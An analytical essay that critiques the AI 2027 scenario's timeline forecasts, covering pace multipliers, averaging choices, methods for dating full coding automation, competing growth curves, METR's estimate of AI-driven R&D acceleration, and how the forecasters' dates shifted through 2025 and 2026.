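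OpenAI's valuation shows how to calculate the pace on one measure. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months to get there, so its pace was about a third of the scenario's.

The multiplier measures only speed, so it misses events that went differently from the forecast. In *AI 2027* the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors put the actual lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. The scenario also has China centralising its AI projects, which hasn't happened. Both differences matter for 2027, when much of the plot is about one company with a secret lead and a Chinese rival trying to catch up. Stretching the dates doesn't show how that plot would change if three companies were level.

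The authors nevertheless judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. They correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would be available but little used, and that coding agents would be starting to change programmers' work. They admit that some other correct predictions were easy. For example, developers were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario came out.

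### How the choice of measures changes the grade

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. But the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

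The 65% depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and most of those were on pace. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. They preferred this because they were most uncertain about what a given amount of computing can achieve, which seems a good reason. The choice of average still moves the forecast date of full coding automation by almost a year.

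| Pace | Where it comes from | Months from April 2025 | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average across categories | 36 | April 2028 |
| 0.65 | Headline grade, February 2026 | 32 | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the 15 predictions | 28 | August 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | 25 | May 2027 |

The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on what counts as the prediction. The horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the published graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical April 2025 model run that reaches the scenario's coding milestone on time.

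0.66 is the right figure for grading the authors, because the mistaken graph is what they showed the public. For re-dating the rest of the scenario, 1.04 is more relevant, because it compares reality with a path that leads to the scenario's dates. The authors did well to publish both, since people who find an error in their own forecast after a year of results are obviously tempted to prefer the more favorable standard.

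By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging, up from 65%. The update also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing for late 2025, which had mostly done well. Dropping old items makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means that the rise can't all be read as faster progress.

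Their worst result in August was on public concern about AI, where the survey they had chosen showed no change. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. One of them later suggested leaving the category out because AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it, and added that doing so would have produced earlier dates. The distinction is sensible, but they should have made it before the survey results came in.

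A pace below 1 did not surprise the authors. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. If reality had followed Lifland's median, with the delay spread evenly, the pace would have been under half, so 65% was faster than his median implied.

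### Three ways to date full coding automation

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a mathematical model that forecasts the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms). It also estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has estimated that requirement in three ways.

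In the original method, someone guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the model calculates when AI will reach it. Its developers now think this method has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what horizon is required or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

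Another method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters can extend that relationship and guess what the company's revenue will be when it reaches full coding automation. But the relationship leaves out profit margins and how much computing a company devotes to customers, which also affect revenue.

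The authors give most weight to the remaining way, which uses how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. In the simplest version,

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (today's speed-up − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The speed-up's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the speed-up in August 2026 is only 1.2, the excess has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 33 months, and gives May 2029.

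| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

All of these inputs have some support. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average speed-up of 4. That was up from 1.25 seven months earlier, so the excess over 1 was doubling every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong new model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

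The survey answers deserve some suspicion. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced open-source developers took longer with the tools than without them. The paper argues that a constant bias wouldn't spoil the trend. That is only partly right, because staff who always report twice the true speed-up would distort both the starting point and the growth of the excess. A true rise from 1 to 2 would appear as 2 to 4.

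### Whether agreement adds confidence

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him "basically the same answer, independently". He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, and noted that stretching *AI 2027* gave a similar date. He hadn't worked out the dates beforehand; he guessed the inputs, and the team ran the calculation.

The methods' agreement would be good evidence if they could easily have disagreed. But one person chose every input, and someone who already expects full coding automation in about 2028 will tend to find a required horizon, a speed-up and a revenue figure plausible if they fit that date. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede they may have been biased without noticing. Lifland did look at the simple speed-up calculation before setting his inputs for it.

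All three methods also use the same forecast of effective compute, so an error in that forecast moves all three dates together. If the errors of three methods have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they are worth only about 1.15 independent methods, by the formula used earlier for benchmarks.

A better test is whether different people get the same answer from the same model, and here they didn't. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although they work together and see the same data. When a reader pointed out in August that their dates weren't converging, Lifland called this somewhat concerning, and another author agreed. The dates seem to depend more on the person than on the method. The team could easily check this by having three authors choose the inputs, one for revenue, one for the time horizon and one for the speed-up, without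 seeing each other's results.

Less than three months after the three methods had agreed, events led the authors to conclude that all three had been too slow.

### Two curves with the same past

A good fit to the past gives little support to a forecast if other models fit equally well but make different forecasts. Suppose an AI's time horizon has doubled four times in the last 16 months and now stands at three hours. This fits a steady curve that doubles every four months. It also fits an accelerating curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, with the first taking 4.7 months and the fourth 3.4. Over those 16 months the two curves never differ by more than about 16%, which is far too little to notice in data as noisy as METR's.

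| Months from now | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 24 hours | 80 hours |
| 24 | 192 hours | 77,000 hours, or nearly 40 working years |

After about 30 months, the accelerating curve exceeds every task length. The past data were almost equally probable under both curves, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 and Bayes' rule leaves their weights almost unchanged. A preference for one curve has to come from something other than how well they fit that data.

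The best-known attack on the original model along these lines is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). Its pseudonymous author, a computational physicist, objected that there were neither good theoretical grounds nor good evidence for the shape of the model's curves. titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the revised model Lifland had released shortly before. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, describes the accelerating curve as the critique's main target. Its author had earlier experimented with the model's code, setting the probability of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspect.

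One argument for acceleration is that an AI that could do any task a person can do would have no limit on its time horizon, so a steady curve must eventually be wrong. But this doesn't show whether the curve bends in 2027 or 2040, or whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or 2% less.

Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that he wasn't sure which alternative titotal preferred. He also argued that publishing the model let others see where the dates came from and improve on it. titotal held that a model needs strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought titotal was right to examine the model's gaps but in several places demanded too close a match with past data.

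Lifland's reply is a good defence of publishing the model, but a weaker one of its dates. If every available model contains a step that nobody can support, choosing the least bad model still leaves that step unsupported. Lifland seems to have partly agreed at the time. His model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, in part because he thought the model might rest on confused reasoning.

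Mowshowitz also has a point, because demanding a closer match with the past wouldn't have settled much. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in one run of the model that titotal criticized. But the model's own developers described the results up to April 2026 as continuing the fast trend since 2024, so a steady curve fits them as well.

Two models from the same authors, dated April and December 2025, show the problem. Both are set to reach full coding automation on the scenario's schedule, yet for the end of 2026 the older model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks and the newer one gives about a year. The forecasts differ by a factor of roughly 17 within the first two years. Both figures are far beyond what METR can measure reliably.

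### When the measure stops meaning one thing

Besides having a ceiling, the time horizon now depends heavily on the kind of task. It summarised AI progress well while models were improving on most software tasks together. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a gap of about four times. It also estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

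In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap for real work. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and those on the *AI 2027* curve are more than 100 times longer.

Much of the disagreement between Naam and Redwood Research may come from how they time the tasks. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a problem, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If company researchers do their own tasks ten times faster than METR's testers would, Naam's gap shrinks to three or four times, close to Redwood Research's estimate. Naam also claims the gap is growing rapidly, while Redwood Research sees no sign of that. This second disagreement matters more for the forecast, since a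 constant gap only delays the date by a few doublings, while a growing one changes the slope of the trend.

### When AI speeds up its own development

A pace measured in 2025 comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. The later chapters of *AI 2027* move fast because AI does the research, so stretching them by the same factor assumes that this feedback works as described. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *sorenj's shortform* remarked that the scenario was still in the part that was easy to predict.

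The first detailed evidence on the harder part came in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside the company for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the data. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

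The AI Futures Project responded within a week. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which they calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, one critic had pointed out that the weakest part of the authors' scorecard was their estimate of AI's help with research, at only 17% of the predicted pace. Nine months later, a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario.

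Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the team's, their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November. The model's first version also predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in significant part because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, that revision went in the wrong direction.

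The authors then kept the model, threw out every run that didn't match the 1.7 and looked at when the remaining runs reached a "superhuman AI researcher". This is an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. The median was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
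| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Filtering the runs is correct if the model is right and AI really is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, but neither is certain. The model gave the observed result a probability of less than 4%, which is also a reason to doubt the model, and the authors looked for what had gone wrong without reaching a firm conclusion. The remaining runs all fit the latest figure because the authors selected them for it, so their fit is not evidence that the model is right.

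A reader who trusted the model in August also shouldn't accept the 1.7 in full. Suppose the reader gave a 96% probability to a true speed-up of 1.2 and 4% to 1.7, and that a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the answer is 1.7. The probability of 1.7 then rises to only 29%. A reader could be nearly certain of 1.7 only if they had distrusted the model beforehand or had other evidence. The authors say they had other evidence, though METR's report was the biggest single influence.

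Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. Under a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

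Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which reached 12-fold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what share of their colleagues they would give up to avoid going back to GPT-5.2, an older model, the median answer was 40%, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. That figure is probably too low for this comparison, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the question wasn't about working without AI.

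His other main objection is that METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would soon produce one that beats experts at everything else, because they expect it to run short of data from other fields. *AI 2027* and the authors' model both assume this step is fairly quick, and METR's report contains no evidence about it.

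Mowshowitz takes a position between the two sides in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. The authors think it is more likely than not, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will also arrive before 2028.

These forecasts can soon be tested against each other. If no superhuman researcher has appeared by the middle of 2027, the filtered model's median date will be several months past, while the trend in reported speed-ups will still be on schedule.

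### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026, the authors made their dates conditional on no deliberate slowdown. Before then, their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. Graders therefore can't be sure whether the earlier dates allowed for slowdowns.

The condition is reasonable for people deciding whether to slow AI down, since they need to know what would happen if they didn't. But it makes the forecasts hard to grade. Forecasters can use it as an excuse, and the forecasts that graders have to set aside aren't a random sample, because companies and governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast.

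We can imagine many worlds like ours. If nobody interfered, AI would reach some milestone in 2027 in half of them (the fast worlds) but not in the rest (the slow worlds). Someone steps in to slow AI down in 50% of the fast worlds and 10% of the slow ones. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 50% chance if nobody interferes is exactly right. But the milestone arrives in only 36% of the worlds without a slowdown, because slowdowns removed a larger share of the fast worlds. A grader who scored only those worlds would call the forecaster overconfident.

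The condition may soon matter. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in model development after several hacking incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. If the companies hold back some models in 2027 and release others, either side will be able to claim that the condition was met or that it wasn't.

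Forecasters could reduce the problem by saying in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as a legal limit on the computing used for training, and by giving a probability for it. They could also publish a second date that allows for slowdowns, which anyone could grade without arguing about what would have happened without a slowdown.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Lifland says his median forecast for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The later forecasts are for different milestones, so only their direction is comparable.

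| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's median date moved four years later in seven months of 2025. The passage of time alone would explain a few months of that at most, because a median drifts later as long as the forecast event hasn't happened. He attributes the changes to corrections in the team's first model, METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down, and early results from the new model. So a good part of the delay came from the team learning about its own calculations, and only some of it from learning about AI.

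The revisions in April 2026 had a better basis, because new models had stayed on the fast trend and METR had improved its measure. But the forecasters also shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly by re-examining data they already had, so they could have made some of that change earlier. Ajeya Cotra found the same kind of avoidable delay in her own time-horizon forecast.

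A forecast can move out four years and then come back without the forecasters having updated badly, because evidence can point one way in one year and the other way in the next. People who publish their reasons and move in both directions are easier to trust than people whose dates never change. But the swings are a reason to be less confident in any one version. In August the forecasters wrote that they felt somewhat more confident, and by November they had moved their dates by one to three years.

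Another year of results won't necessarily narrow a forecast's range of dates. When a reader asked about this, an author at the AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that if progress were slower than expected, they might become less certain because the remaining probability would spread over many more years. Someone using their forecasts for 2027 should therefore probably keep some weight on the January 2026 dates as well as the November ones, since the same people believed both within a year.
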